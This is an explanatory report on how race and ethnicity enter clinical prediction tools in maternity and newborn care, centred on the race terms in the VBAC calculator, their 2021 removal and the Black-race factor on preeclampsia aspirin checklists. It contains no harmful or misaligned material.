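# Race and ethnicity as inputs to clinical prediction models in maternity and newborn care

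## Prediction models in maternity and newborn care, and what race records in them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates the probability of an outcome from a patient's recorded characteristics. Obstetricians use such models to judge how likely a woman is to develop preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy, with damage to other organs) or to deliver vaginally after an earlier cesarean. Neonatologists use them to estimate which very preterm infants will develop chronic lung disease. Most of the inputs are characteristics such as age, weight, blood pressure and previous births. Some models also include the patient's race or ethnicity, and the part of the formula that changes the estimate according to this input is called the race term.

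Visweswaran, Sadhu and colleagues (2025), in *Online database of clinical algorithms with race and ethnicity*, found that developers usually justified including race with epidemiological data in which outcomes differed between racial groups. These differences are large in maternity and newborn care.

### The gaps in outcomes

The American figures below are the most recent available by race.

| Mother's recorded group | Maternal deaths per 100,000 live births, 2024 | Preterm births | Infant deaths per 1,000 live births, 2024 |
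|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 44.8 | 14.7% | 10.98 |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | not published | 12.5% | 9.20 |
| Pacific Islander | not published | 12.3% | 7.90 |
| Hispanic | 12.1 | 10.1% | 4.88 |
| White | 14.2 | 9.5% | 4.41 |
| Asian | 18.1 | 9.1% | 3.72 |
| All | 17.9 | 10.41% | 5.52 |

The maternal column comes from *Maternal Mortality Rates in the United States, 2024* (Hoyert, 2026), which counts women who died during pregnancy or within 42 days of its end from a cause related to the pregnancy. Black women died at about three times the rate of White women, a difference of roughly 31 deaths per 100,000 births. Rates for smaller groups vary widely from year to year. The Asian rate rose from 10.7 to 18.1 in a single year as deaths rose from 23 to 41, but the increase was not statistically significant. The official table gives no rate for American Indian and Alaska Native women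 because the numbers are too small to be reliable. According to TechTarget, the charity March of Dimes puts their rate at 60.8, compared with 53.7 for Black women. The charity's rates for Black, White and Hispanic women are all higher than the official 2024 rates, so the two sets should not be mixed.

*Infant Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Ely and Driscoll, 2026) reports that infants of Black women died at about two and a half times the rate of infants of White women. Early birth accounts for much of this gap. Two thirds of all infants who died were born before 37 weeks. Disorders related to short gestation and low birth weight were the leading cause of death for infants of Black women, while congenital malformations were the leading cause in most other groups.

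The official overall preterm rate was 10.41% in both 2024 and 2025 (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026, *Births*). The breakdown by race is from March of Dimes, as reported by Deseret News (2025). In Britain too, the national enquiry into maternal deaths has found higher rates among Black women for many years.

### From inputs to a probability

Logistic regression is the standard tool for this kind of prediction. The model multiplies each input by a number called its coefficient and adds up the results. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. The odds are the probability that the outcome happens divided by the probability that it does not.

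Take a cut-down model of vaginal birth after cesarean with two yes-or-no inputs, each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

log-odds of success = 0.65 + 0.90 × (earlier vaginal birth) − 0.67 × (recorded as Black)

The constant, 0.65, stands for everything else about this patient, such as her age and weight. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), where L is the log-odds. If she has had no earlier vaginal birth and is not recorded as Black, L is 0.65 and the probability is 65.7%. If she is recorded as Black and nothing else changes, L falls to −0.02 and the probability to 49.5%.

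The 0.90 is made up for the example, but the other two numbers match a real case. Consumer Reports entered one woman's details into the calculator then in use and got 65.7% without the "African American" box ticked and 49.5% with it ticked.

Raising e to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the input multiplies the odds. Here e^(−0.67) is about 0.51, so the race entry roughly halves the odds, from 1.92 to 0.98, and reduces the probability by about a quarter. The change in percentage points depends on the patient's starting probability. For a woman with an earlier vaginal birth, the same coefficient lowers the estimate from 82.5% to 70.7%, a drop of 12 points instead of 16. For an outcome with a starting risk of 2%, the drop would be one point. Estimating the effect on a given patient therefore requires her other inputs as well as the published odds ratio.

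A fitting procedure sets the coefficients to the values that make the outcomes in a past set of patients most probable under the formula. The race coefficient is then the difference between the groups that the other inputs don't account for, whatever its cause.

How an estimate affects care depends on the decision threshold, the predicted risk at which a clinician or guideline changes what is offered. Consumer Reports describes a rough threshold of 60% for attempting a vaginal birth after cesarean. The woman in its example is above 60% with one race entry and below it with the other, while the woman at 82.5% stays above it either way. This is why Visweswaran and colleagues expect that removing race from an algorithm will alter every patient's result but change the clinical decision for only a small subset. That subset may still be sizeable if many patients have estimates near the threshold.

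### How to tell whether a model is any good

The two most important properties of a prediction model are discrimination and calibration, and a model can have one without the other. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people by risk. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen woman who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen woman who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed risks. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk to each of 1,000 women, about 200 of them should have the outcome.

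Calibration and discrimination are separate properties. A model that assigned every pregnant woman in the United States the national preterm birth rate, 10.41%, would be perfectly calibrated overall but have an AUC of 0.5, because it would rank no woman above another. It would underestimate the risk for Black women, whose rate is 14.7%, and overestimate it for White women, whose rate is 9.5%. Good calibration in the whole population can therefore hide errors in opposite directions among groups within it. Conversely, halving every prediction from a model that ranks women well would ruin its calibration but leave its AUC unchanged.

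Models that predict pregnancy outcomes are mediocre. *Machine learning to predict adverse perinatal outcomes* (Zhang, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies of models built on routine clinical data. The median AUC was 0.73 for preterm birth, 0.68 for babies small for their gestational age and 0.75 for stillbirth. In studies that tried both methods, machine learning improved the AUC over logistic regression by a median of only 0.01 for preterm birth and for small babies, which was not statistically significant, and by only 0.02 for stillbirth. Only 11 of the 90 studies tested a model on data from outside the development set, and missing calibration was a common reason for rating a study at high risk of bias.

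The same review found no input that was a strong predictor across models. Maternal age, blood pressure, parity (the number of previous births) and body mass index recur most often. Race is not among the inputs that appear in more than 30% of the best models, perhaps partly because so many of the studies come from countries such as China, Iran and South Korea. The lack of strong predictors still matters for race, because a proxy (a variable that is merely correlated with unmeasured causes) can improve a model's fit more when the direct measurements explain little.

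### What the race field contains

Race and ethnicity are administrative categories that differ by country. According to Visweswaran and colleagues, the US Office of Management and Budget recognizes six racial categories: White, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander, and Middle Eastern or North African. It also recognizes Hispanic or Latino as an ethnicity. There were four racial categories in 1977, and Middle Eastern or North African was added only in 2024. Britain's Office for National Statistics uses five broad ethnic groups: Asian, Black, Mixed or Multiple, White, and Other. It has no Hispanic group, and "Asian" in British data mostly means people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, whereas the American category also includes large Chinese, Filipino and Vietnamese populations. It is therefore unclear what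 a coefficient for "Asian" estimated in London would mean in Los Angeles.

The person who reports race also varies. On an American birth certificate, this is normally the mother. Ely and Driscoll classify infant deaths by the mother's race on the birth certificate, which they consider more accurate than the race on the infant's death certificate, which someone else has to supply. Maternal death rates cannot avoid this problem because they take deaths from death certificates and births from birth certificates.

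Clinical records often have no entry for race, or contradictory ones. The review *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* summarizes a Canadian study in which family doctors had recorded race for 1.4% of patients. English records can hold several entries for one person, and these may not agree. In *Development of an algorithm for ethnicity recording in cohorts*, Shiekh, Williams and Axson (2025) used the general-practice and hospital records of 54 million patients and applied priority rules to choose each person's most likely ethnicity. In American vital statistics, statisticians impute missing entries by assigning a likely value, as they did for the mother's race in 8.4% of births in 2024.

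These categories fit people of mixed origin poorly. Hoyert's racial groups contain only women who reported a single race, and women of multiple races are counted only in the national total. The old calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean had two yes-or-no questions, "African-American?" and "Hispanic?", according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Researchers remove race from childbirth calculator in effort to advance equity* (2021). A woman with one Black and one White parent had to pick an answer, and her choice affected the probability she was given. Visweswaran and colleagues counted 49 different race and ethnicity categories across the calculators they catalogued. Many calculators group small populations together as "other", usually without saying who that includes. Adibi and Sadatsafavi's *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) describes a set of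 lung-function equations whose "Other" category, also used for people of mixed origin, averaged the coefficients of the four named groups, although that average may not match any patient.

Genetic ancestry, as distinct from race, is the share of a person's genome that resembles that of reference populations. Laboratories estimate it from DNA, and it varies by degree, whereas a race field has fixed categories. A woman with one Black and one White parent may tick "Black" and be recorded the same way as a woman with two Black parents, though their ancestry differs a great deal. There is also more genetic variation within racial categories than between them. Self-reported race and measured ancestry are correlated, but studies that compare them find real disagreement. Prediction models in maternity and newborn care use the recorded race category rather than ancestry estimated from DNA.

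### Three uses of the same field

People who argue about race in medicine often conflate uses of it that have little in common. The disputed use is race as a model input, which changes the number that the clinician sees for an individual patient.

Race can be used as a label for checking a model's performance without being part of the formula. An evaluator runs the model, then sorts the patients by recorded race and compares predicted with observed risk in each group. A hospital that removes race from the formula still needs it in patient records for this check. The check can also reveal errors in tools that never had a race input. Visweswaran and colleagues list the transcutaneous bilirubinometer, which measures newborn jaundice through the skin, among the tools whose performance varies with skin color and is typically worse on darker skin.

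Race also appears in causal research, which aims to explain why outcomes differ. *Persistence of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Adverse Maternal and Birth Outcomes*, for example, compares births among women physicians, who share a profession and have similar education. It adjusts for body mass index, smoking, insurance and other characteristics, but notes that these are not confounders in the traditional sense because none of them causes a person's race. A prediction model doesn't require this causal reasoning, because its race coefficient can improve the forecast without explaining why outcomes differ. Reading the coefficient as an explanation is a recurring mistake in this debate.

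### Which tools use race

Five kinds of tool in maternity and newborn care have used race or ethnicity. The last two in the table are reference ranges, which compare a measurement with what is normal rather than estimate a probability. In these, race changes the cut-off.

| Tool | Direction of the adjustment | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean (VBAC) | Lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women | Removed in 2021 |
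| Preeclampsia model of the Fetal Medicine Foundation, a London charity | Higher risk for Black women and, less strongly, South Asian women | Still an input in the standard version |
| US Neonatal Research Network's estimator of bronchopulmonary dysplasia (BPD), the chronic lung disease of very preterm infants | Lower risk for Black than for White infants with otherwise equal inputs | Present in the 2011 version; the network published a new estimator in 2022 |
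| Fetal growth charts | Lower expected weight for several non-White groups, so fewer of their babies count as small | Mixed: a single US chart appeared in 2022, but some customized charts keep ethnicity |
| Hemoglobin cut-offs for anemia in pregnancy | Lower cut-off for Black women, so fewer count as anemic | Removed from the main US guidance |

Whether an adjustment helps a patient depends on the care that follows from it. A higher predicted risk of preeclampsia can bring a woman low-dose aspirin and closer monitoring, while a lower predicted chance of vaginal birth can steer her toward another cesarean. The older American rule for hemoglobin subtracted 0.8 grams per deciliter from the anemia cut-off for Black patients. The usual cut-off in early pregnancy is 11.0, so a woman at 10.5 would be diagnosed with anemia and treated if she was White but not if she was Black. AONL's *Experts explain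 how to eliminate race-based algorithms to improve care* reports that Tanise Branche, a physician at Temple University in Philadelphia whose department abandoned such a policy, blames it for additional hemorrhages and transfusions among Black patients.

Across medicine, Visweswaran and colleagues found 42 risk calculators that use race or ethnicity, five laboratory tests whose reference ranges differ by race, and one race-based treatment recommendation. Developers had since revised seven of these 48 to leave race out, including the VBAC calculator and the anemia cut-offs. The count is best read as a minimum, because the search excluded machine-learning medical software, whose makers seldom publish its inputs.

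Efforts to remove race from clinical tools accelerated after a 2020 paper by Vyas and colleagues listed tools that used it, by specialty. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that by May 2026, medical societies had also removed race from equations for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk. But two societies refused to remove it from those for thoracic surgery and osteoporotic fractures, arguing that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

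Officially withdrawing a race term does not immediately end its use. The race questions were removed from the VBAC calculator in 2021, but a coalition of Philadelphia-area health systems did not announce until October 2024 that all its members had moved to the race-neutral version, according to DELCO Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments*.

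## Race in the calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean

A woman who has had one cesarean can schedule another or attempt a vaginal birth, called a trial of labor after cesarean (TOLAC). Every further cesarean makes later pregnancies riskier, while labor can tear the scar in the uterus. Rubashkin (2022), in *Why Equitable Access to Vaginal Birth Requires Abolition of Race-Based Medicine*, puts the risk of a tear at 0.5% and notes that about one tear in twelve kills the baby or damages its brain. That is roughly 4 in 10,000 attempts. Labor far more often ends in an unplanned cesarean, which causes more complications than a scheduled one. The choice therefore depends in part on how likely labor is to end in a vaginal birth, which the VBAC calculator estimates.

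"Success" here means a vaginal birth among women who attempted one. The VBAC rate measures vaginal births among all women with an earlier cesarean, including those who never tried for a vaginal birth. A hospital that lets more women try can raise its VBAC rate while its success rate stays the same.

### The 2007 equation

The Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units (MFMU) Network, a group of academic hospitals that the US National Institutes of Health funds, published the calculator in *Development of a nomogram for prediction of vaginal birth after cesarean delivery* (2007). Its researchers used the records of 7,660 women at 19 academic centers. Each had had one cesarean with a low horizontal cut and then attempted labor at term with a single baby lying head down. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with six inputs, all of which a doctor can establish at the first prenatal visit. Race and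 ethnicity count as one input but take up two terms in the equation:

log-odds of success = 3.766 − 0.039 × (age) − 0.060 × (body mass index) − 0.671 × (Black) − 0.680 × (Hispanic) + 0.888 × (any earlier vaginal birth) + 1.003 × (vaginal birth since the cesarean) − 0.632 × (recurring reason for the cesarean)

A recurring reason for a cesarean is one that may well come up again, mainly an "arrest", in which the cervix stops opening or the baby stops descending. A breech baby is a non-recurring reason.

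The −0.67 in the cut-down model above is the term for Black women, and the term for Hispanic women is almost the same. Each roughly halves the predicted odds of success, as Rubashkin also reports. Being recorded as Black lowered a woman's estimate slightly more than having had her first cesarean for arrested labor, and by the same amount as adding 11 points of body mass index or 17 years of age. Asian and Indigenous women had no term of their own, so the equation treated them as White.

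### One patient and the 60% threshold

For example, a 30-year-old woman might have a body mass index of 30, no previous vaginal births and a non-recurring reason for her cesarean. Without a race term, her log-odds of vaginal birth are 3.766 − 1.170 − 1.800 = 0.796, a probability of 68.9%. If her doctor records her as Black, the log-odds fall to 0.125 and the probability to 53.1%. The first row of the table shows this patient, and the other two rows change one fact about her history.

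| History | Neither Black nor Hispanic | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaginal birth, non-recurring reason | 68.9% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| No vaginal birth, recurring reason | 54.1% | 37.6% | 37.4% |
| Vaginal birth before the cesarean, non-recurring reason | 84.3% | 73.4% | 73.2% |

With a threshold of 60%, the race entry changes the advice only in the first row. The woman in the second row is below the threshold whatever her race, and the woman in the third is above it. The Black term lowered a patient's estimate below the threshold if it would otherwise have been between 60% and about 75%. Many women with no earlier vaginal birth fall in that range.

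The threshold came from a later study by the same network. Among women who scored below 60%, 3.1% of those who attempted labor had a complication, or had a baby with one, compared with 1.5% of those who scheduled a cesarean, according to Rubashkin. The network and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG) took this doubling of risk as a reason to suggest that a scheduled cesarean could be safer below 60% or 70%. But the difference is about one extra complication for every 60 women who attempt labor, and the comparison doesn't account for the effects of another cesarean on later pregnancies. The women also weren't randomized, so those who chose labor may have differed from those who chose surgery. In addition, the scores included the race terms, which moved some Black and Hispanic women from above the threshold to below it. Rubashkin, Asiodu and colleagues (2024) suggest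 in *Automating Racism* that researchers may need to recheck the finding with a race-neutral model.

### A failed labor is partly a decision

Unlike most prediction models, the calculator for vaginal birth after cesarean predicts an outcome that depends partly on staff decisions. A trial of labor usually fails when staff decide that labor has stalled or that the baby's heart rate looks worrying, and perform a cesarean.

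*Validation of a Prediction Model for Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery* (Maykin, Mularz and colleagues, 2017) gives the reasons for 166 such cesareans at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Staff attributed 93 to arrested labor and 52 to the baby's heart-rate tracing. Eleven were elective, meaning the patient asked for the operation without a clear obstetric need. Many of these operations were surely necessary, but two competent obstetricians can disagree about when a slow labor has become arrested, and the records contain only the decision.

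Success rates also vary widely from place to place. At UCLA, 71% of attempts succeeded. *Validation of the prediction model for success of vaginal birth* reports 52% among 502 women who labored between 2002 and 2007. Misgan, Gedefaw and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Delivery Prediction Model*, found 69% in Addis Ababa and cite 91.5% in a Japanese study. They attribute the differences to maternity systems, criteria for allowing labor and the mix of patients.

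Unequal management of labor could produce the whole race term even if there were no difference between women's bodies. Suppose that 75% of women in each of two groups would deliver vaginally under identical management, but that in one group staff operate too early in one in five of the labors that would have succeeded. Success in that group falls to 60%, and the odds fall from 3 to 1.5. A regression fitted to these records would give membership of that group a coefficient of −0.69. The corresponding coefficients in the 2007 equation are −0.67 and −0.68.

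This arithmetic shows only that early intervention would be enough to explain the coefficient. To show that it happened, researchers would need records of how long staff let comparable Black and White women labor before operating, and the published evidence is weaker than that. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Trial of Labor After Cesarean Attempts* (Foley, Blee and colleagues, 2025) reports, from charts at one health system, that staff gave "maternal status" as the reason for ending labor more often for Black women than for White women. The label covered exhaustion and a patient's wish to stop, but also uterine rupture, an emergency. This finding is consistent with unequal management, but it could also arise if Black women's labors were harder for reasons that the charts omit. The paper calls for research into how much time staff allow before they operate.

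Comparing success rates across settings gives another clue about what the race terms captured.

| Setting | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, 2007–2015 | 73% | 61% | 70% | 79% |
| One health system, 2017–2024 | 75% | 66% | 77% | 58% |
| United States, after the 2021 revision | 77.2% | 67.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |

The first row comes from Maykin and colleagues' counts, the second from Foley and colleagues, and the third from *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025). None of the rates adjusts for age, weight or obstetric history, so they aren't directly comparable with the coefficients. Even so, the Hispanic term looks wrong for these women. If Hispanic ethnicity halved the odds, a White success rate of 77% would imply about 63% for otherwise similar Hispanic women, but the national figure is 75%. At UCLA, the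 odds ratio for Hispanic women against everyone else was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.34), and the interval excludes one half. If the term reflected a stable biological trait, its effect should be present at every hospital.

The gap for Black women, by contrast, appears in every row. Maykin and colleagues report that ethnicity did not predict success at UCLA, but their sample included only 31 Black women. The odds ratio for these women was 0.64, not far from the 2007 estimate, and its interval ran from 0.31 to 1.32, so the result is consistent with both a halving of the odds and no effect.

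### From the score to the consultation

Rubashkin and colleagues interviewed 17 clinicians and 31 patients at four sites in 2019 and 2020, and recorded 14 prenatal visits, to study how the calculator was used in practice. One clinician described a firm rule that patients who scored below 63% got a cesarean. A practice with cutoffs changed its records system so that doctors had to sort their patients by score, partly to identify colleagues who supported attempts at vaginal birth by low-scoring women. At other sites, clinicians used the score only to start a conversation, and some had stopped using it because it made no difference to patients who had already made up their minds.

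A patient the study calls Beatriz had a Hispanic mother and a White father. Her obstetrician told her that she looked White and that marking her as Hispanic would lower her score. She scored 56% as White and 40% as Hispanic, at a site that used cutoffs. Chloe, who was Black and scored 25%, asked about a vaginal birth and was told that the practice would schedule her cesarean. The doctor named her weight, race and age as the reasons only after she pressed. Another Black patient, Destiny, scored 12%. Her doctor supported her despite a colleague's objections, and she delivered vaginally.

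Patients objected to the race question as well as to low scores. UCSF Bixby Center's *A patient-led approach to vaginal birth after c-section*, which summarizes further work from the same project, quotes Marta, a Hispanic woman with a score of 25%: "Like why would my race change what my body does". Black and Latina women who wanted a vaginal birth often had to reject the use of race in the calculation before they could go ahead with their plans. Many patients did not base their decision on the score. A White woman with a score of 77%, whose doctor told her that her factors were in her favor, scheduled a cesarean anyway.

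These interviews show that some clinicians used the score to refuse or discourage labor, and that the race terms could push a patient under a cutoff. They can't show how often this happened, because most of the participants came from two California hospitals that had no cutoffs, and only four patients identified solely as Black. A sample of 31 patients is too small to support Rubashkin and colleagues' conclusion that the calculator led to fewer attempts among minority patients. A national survey of nurse-midwives that they cite gives a better idea of how common these practices were. In that survey, 40% of the midwives said that the physicians they worked with required the calculator, and another 21% reported cutoffs that prohibited or discouraged an attempt.

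In *Evaluating the Elimination of Race from VBAC Calculators*, a guide for New York City's health department, Bervell, Hsiao and colleagues warn of a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The phrase fits the VBAC rate, because a low score that leads a woman to have a scheduled cesarean lowers the rate for her group. It fits the success rate less well, because that rate counts only women who labor. The calculator's use also could not have affected the data behind it, which come from women who received care between 1999 and 2002, before it existed, according to the MFMU Network's *Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, the website that hosts the current version. A low score could reduce success among women who do labor only if it made staff quicker to give up on a vaginal birth. That is plausible, but the interviews did not test it.

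### The revision of 2021

In 2021 the network published a new equation without race. In *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean in Term Gestations*, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) drew 11,687 eligible women from the same registry, 74% of whom had given birth vaginally. They randomly split the women into two halves, one to build the model and one to test it. To build it, they started with everything known at a first prenatal visit except race and ethnicity, then dropped inputs that were not statistically significant. The final model uses age, height, weight before pregnancy, the reason for the earlier cesarean, obstetric history and chronic hypertension that requires medication. Height and weight replaced body mass index, and treated hypertension was added.

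The AUC was 0.75, the same as before. Race made little difference to the ranking partly because obstetric history has such a large effect. In the 2007 equation, a woman who had given birth vaginally since her cesarean received both of the equation's positive terms, which together multiplied her odds of another vaginal birth by 6.6. Misgan and colleagues had already tested that equation without its race terms on 268 women in Ethiopia, where they saw no racial variation worth recording, and also got an AUC of 0.75.

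However, an unchanged AUC does not guarantee good calibration. Calibration seems to have been poor in Addis Ababa, where the median predicted chance was 81.5% but 69.4% of the women succeeded. Grobman and colleagues describe the 2021 model's calibration as excellent, but their description applies to the study population as a whole. Defenders of race terms rightly object that if Black women's success is lower for reasons the remaining inputs miss, a formula without race will overestimate their chances on average and underestimate White women's.

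Studies at other hospitals have so far favored the new formula. Syed, McFadden and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean*, found that both versions performed similarly at an academic community hospital, but the new one's predictions were closer to observed success rates when they grouped patients into tenths by predicted probability. In *Assessing the predictive accuracy of the new vaginal birth after cesarean delivery*, most White and Asian women who delivered vaginally had scored above 65% on the old calculator, while most Black and Hispanic women who did so had scored lower. Bervell and colleagues describe a chart review of 302 attempts at vaginal birth with the same pattern. Among women who delivered vaginally, the old formula would have given an unfavorable score to 44.6% of Hispanic women and 43.9% of Black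 women, compared with 9.5% and 12.1% under a race-neutral formula.

Those last figures make the race-neutral formula look better than it is because they cover only women who gave birth vaginally. Any tool that gives everyone a higher score will look better on that test. A fair comparison would also count the women who got a favorable score and then needed an unplanned cesarean.

Two years later, Grobman, Sandoval and colleagues (2023) published a version for use at admission in *Prediction of Vaginal Birth after Cesarean Using Information at Admission for Delivery*. It also omits race, but adds information from the end of pregnancy. The new inputs include the week of pregnancy, how far the cervix has opened and thinned, and how low the baby's head lies (Medical Algorithms, *Model of Grobman et al for Predicting Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*). Because it needs these measurements, the estimate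 comes too late for a woman who had to book an operating room weeks earlier. Both versions are still based on labors from 1999 to 2002, and the network warns users on its website not to base a decision on the estimate alone.

### What happened after the race terms went

If the race terms had been keeping many Black and Hispanic women from attempting labor, attempts should have risen after the terms were removed. Hikade and colleagues looked for this rise in national data using an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before a known date and tests whether the rate departs from it afterwards. This keeps a rise that was already under way from being counted as an effect of the change.

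They found no departure. The rate ratios for attempts and for vaginal births, where 1 means no change, ranged from 0.99 to 1.04 across the whole eligible population and, separately, among Hispanic, Asian, Black and White women. Every confidence interval included 1. Even the highest ratio would raise a VBAC rate of about 15% by only about half a percentage point.

Foley and colleagues found a more hopeful result, but their design was weaker. They compared 1,905 births in their health system across three periods, setting aside the months from February 2020 to May 2021 because of the pandemic. The odds that a woman attempted labor were 63% higher after June 2021 than before February 2020. The success rate among those who tried did not change significantly.

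Foley and colleagues' study has no comparison group, and the national VBAC rate was already rising. *Racial, Ethnic, and Geographic Differences in Vaginal Birth After Cesarean Delivery* reports an increase from 10.0% in 2011 to 14.7% in 2021, or 3.9% a year. At that pace, the rate would have grown by nearly a fifth between the midpoints of the study's first and last periods even if the calculator had no effect. The study's increase looks larger than that, but in a single health system, a new policy or a few new doctors could account for the difference. The national study is the better guide to the average effect.

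Foley and colleagues also found that Black women attempted labor more often than White women over the whole study, 52% against 34%. Rubashkin cites an analysis in which 75% of Black women, 54% of Hispanic women and 43% of White women preferred a vaginal birth after a cesarean. Black women could therefore have had a higher attempt rate than White women even if doctors talked more of them out of it.

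One small analysis suggests that the revision did harm. In *Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, McNealey, Steimle and Garcia ran both calculators on 451 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, 85% of them Black. Of the 282 patients who scored above 60% on the old version, 118 fell below 60% on the new one, while only 8 of the other 169 rose above it. The evidence is weak because it comes from a student conference abstract on a single hospital. The abstract also doesn't report birth outcomes, so it can't show which calculator was more accurate.

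The direction of the result is also hard to explain. Dropping a term that halved the odds should raise most Black women's scores. White women's scores could fall, because the refitted equation spreads the old penalty over everyone, but only about 35 of the 451 patients were neither Black nor Hispanic. At least 83 of the 118 who dropped below the cutoff must therefore have been Black or Hispanic women, whose scores no longer included the penalty. High rates of treated hypertension or heavier weights might explain this, as might a data entry error. The chart review in Bervell and colleagues' guide points the opposite way. Until someone repeats the Atlanta comparison with data on outcomes, it gives little reason to bring the race terms back.

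### Why a new formula may change little

Many clinicians never relied on the old calculator. Cron, Shapiro and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Clinician Knowledge About Race Adjustment in the Vaginal Birth After Cesarean*, sent a survey to 356 obstetric staff at NewYork-Presbyterian, a hospital system that had joined a city coalition against race adjustment. Of the 125 who answered, 65% used a validated calculator, and 23% did not know in 2022 that the calculator had been revised. Awareness was probably no better elsewhere, given that only 35% responded and the system was campaigning on the issue.

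The change was also gradual. Some clinicians interviewed by Rubashkin and colleagues had started entering every patient as White before 2021, or had stopped using the calculator. A time-series analysis tests for a break at one date, so it will miss a shift that some doctors made two years early and others two years late. The race terms also altered the advice only for women within a certain range of scores, and only where staff enforced a cutoff, so a real effect at those hospitals could disappear in a national average.

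For most women, the larger obstacle is finding a hospital that allows labor after a cesarean. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Limited labor after c-section reported in most counties* reports that it is available in about 16% of US counties. Laura Attanasio, one of the researchers behind that estimate, believes that the national VBAC rate is rising because hospitals that already offered VBACs are doing more of them, and that access is not spreading. Rubashkin traces the shortage to the late 1990s, when ACOG responded to research on uterine rupture by recommending that a surgical team be immediately available wherever women attempt labor after a cesarean. Many hospitals couldn't afford that. Between 1996 and 2004, three years before the calculator existed, the national VBAC rate fell from 28.3% to 9.2%, a much larger change than any revision of the calculator has caused.

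### Whether a VBAC calculator can be race-neutral

Rubashkin argues that deleting the race terms cannot make the calculator neutral as long as cesarean care is unequal. Black and Hispanic women have more unnecessary cesareans at their first birth, so more of them later face the calculator, which treats every earlier cesarean as if it had been necessary. He also argues that two of the remaining inputs, weight and hypertension, partly reflect racism, citing research that links lethal policing in a neighborhood to higher rates of both among women. Black and Hispanic patients may therefore still have low scores more often. Simulated scores from the revised formula do still differ slightly by race. Finally, the formula does not measure how willing a hospital's staff are to wait, so the score may attribute to the woman an effect of the hospital.

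The point about the first birth is stronger than he makes it. If staff gave up too early on a woman's first labor, her chart will list "arrest", and the new calculator, like the old one, will lower her estimated chance of a vaginal birth. It treats the staff's decision as if it were a fact about her pelvis. Yet her real chance may be better than average, since nothing was obstructing the first labor.

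Cron and colleagues reply that the revised calculator is an objective starting point for a conversation that can promote equity, provided that nobody attaches a cutoff to it. Without it, doctors would rely on their own impressions, and there is little reason to expect those to be fairer. The fact that a forecast's inputs have social causes is also no reason to reject it. If hypertension lowers the chance of a vaginal birth, a woman with hypertension is better off knowing that, whatever caused her condition.

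Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. Rubashkin shows that "race-neutral" is the wrong description of a formula fitted to unequal care, but the estimate can still be useful to a patient who wants to know what tends to happen in hospitals as they are. He also accepts that removing race will reduce the worst effects. His charge that the calculator undermines consent depends mainly on hospitals' use of cutoffs. An imperfect estimate does little harm to a woman who hears "53%" and then makes her own choice, but a hospital that refuses a woman because her estimate is 59% takes that choice away. Neither Hikade and colleagues nor Foley and colleagues recorded whether hospitals kept their cutoffs after 2021.

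## Race in screening for preeclampsia

Whereas race counted against women in the VBAC calculator, in screening for preeclampsia it can qualify them for a preventive drug.

Preeclampsia appears after 20 weeks of pregnancy, often with protein in the urine. The definitive treatment is to deliver the placenta. Women at high risk can take a small daily dose of aspirin from about 12 weeks. In the trials pooled for the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Preeclampsia and Related Morbidity and Mortality*, aspirin reduced preeclampsia by 15% and deaths of babies around birth by 21%, with no clear evidence of harm.

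Aspirin is also cheap, so failing to offer it to a woman who would have benefited usually does more harm than giving it to one who didn't need it. Overestimating a woman's risk of preeclampsia therefore does less harm than the VBAC calculator did by underestimating her chance of a successful vaginal birth.

### Race on the aspirin checklists

Most American clinicians judge the risk from a woman's medical history. The Task Force, an independent panel that issues advice on preventive care, gives them a checklist meant to identify women with at least an 8% chance of preeclampsia. It recommends aspirin for women with any one of the high-risk factors, which are preeclampsia in an earlier pregnancy, twins, chronic hypertension, diabetes, kidney disease and autoimmune disease. Being Black is a moderate factor, as are a first pregnancy, a body mass index above 30, a mother or sister who had preeclampsia,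 being 35 or older, in vitro conception and lower income. Women with two or more moderate factors "may also benefit" from aspirin.

The entry reads "Black persons (due to social, rather than biological, factors)". A footnote attributes the higher risk to inequities in health exposures, access to care and resources. Whether the causes are wholly social is still unsettled. *Genetically Estimated Ancestry and the Risk of Pre-Eclampsia* calls for research into biological pathways as well, while Johns Hopkins Medicine reports a higher risk among US-born than foreign-born Black women. Whatever the explanation, being Black adds one factor to the count.

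Counting Black race as a moderate factor changes the result for a Black woman who has exactly one other moderate factor and no high-risk one. A healthy 28-year-old in her first pregnancy has one moderate factor if she is White and two if she is Black, so every Black woman expecting her first child meets the criterion, as does every Black woman with a lower income. For Black women with lower incomes, the checklist may count the same disadvantage twice, since the Task Force gives the same social explanation for both factors.

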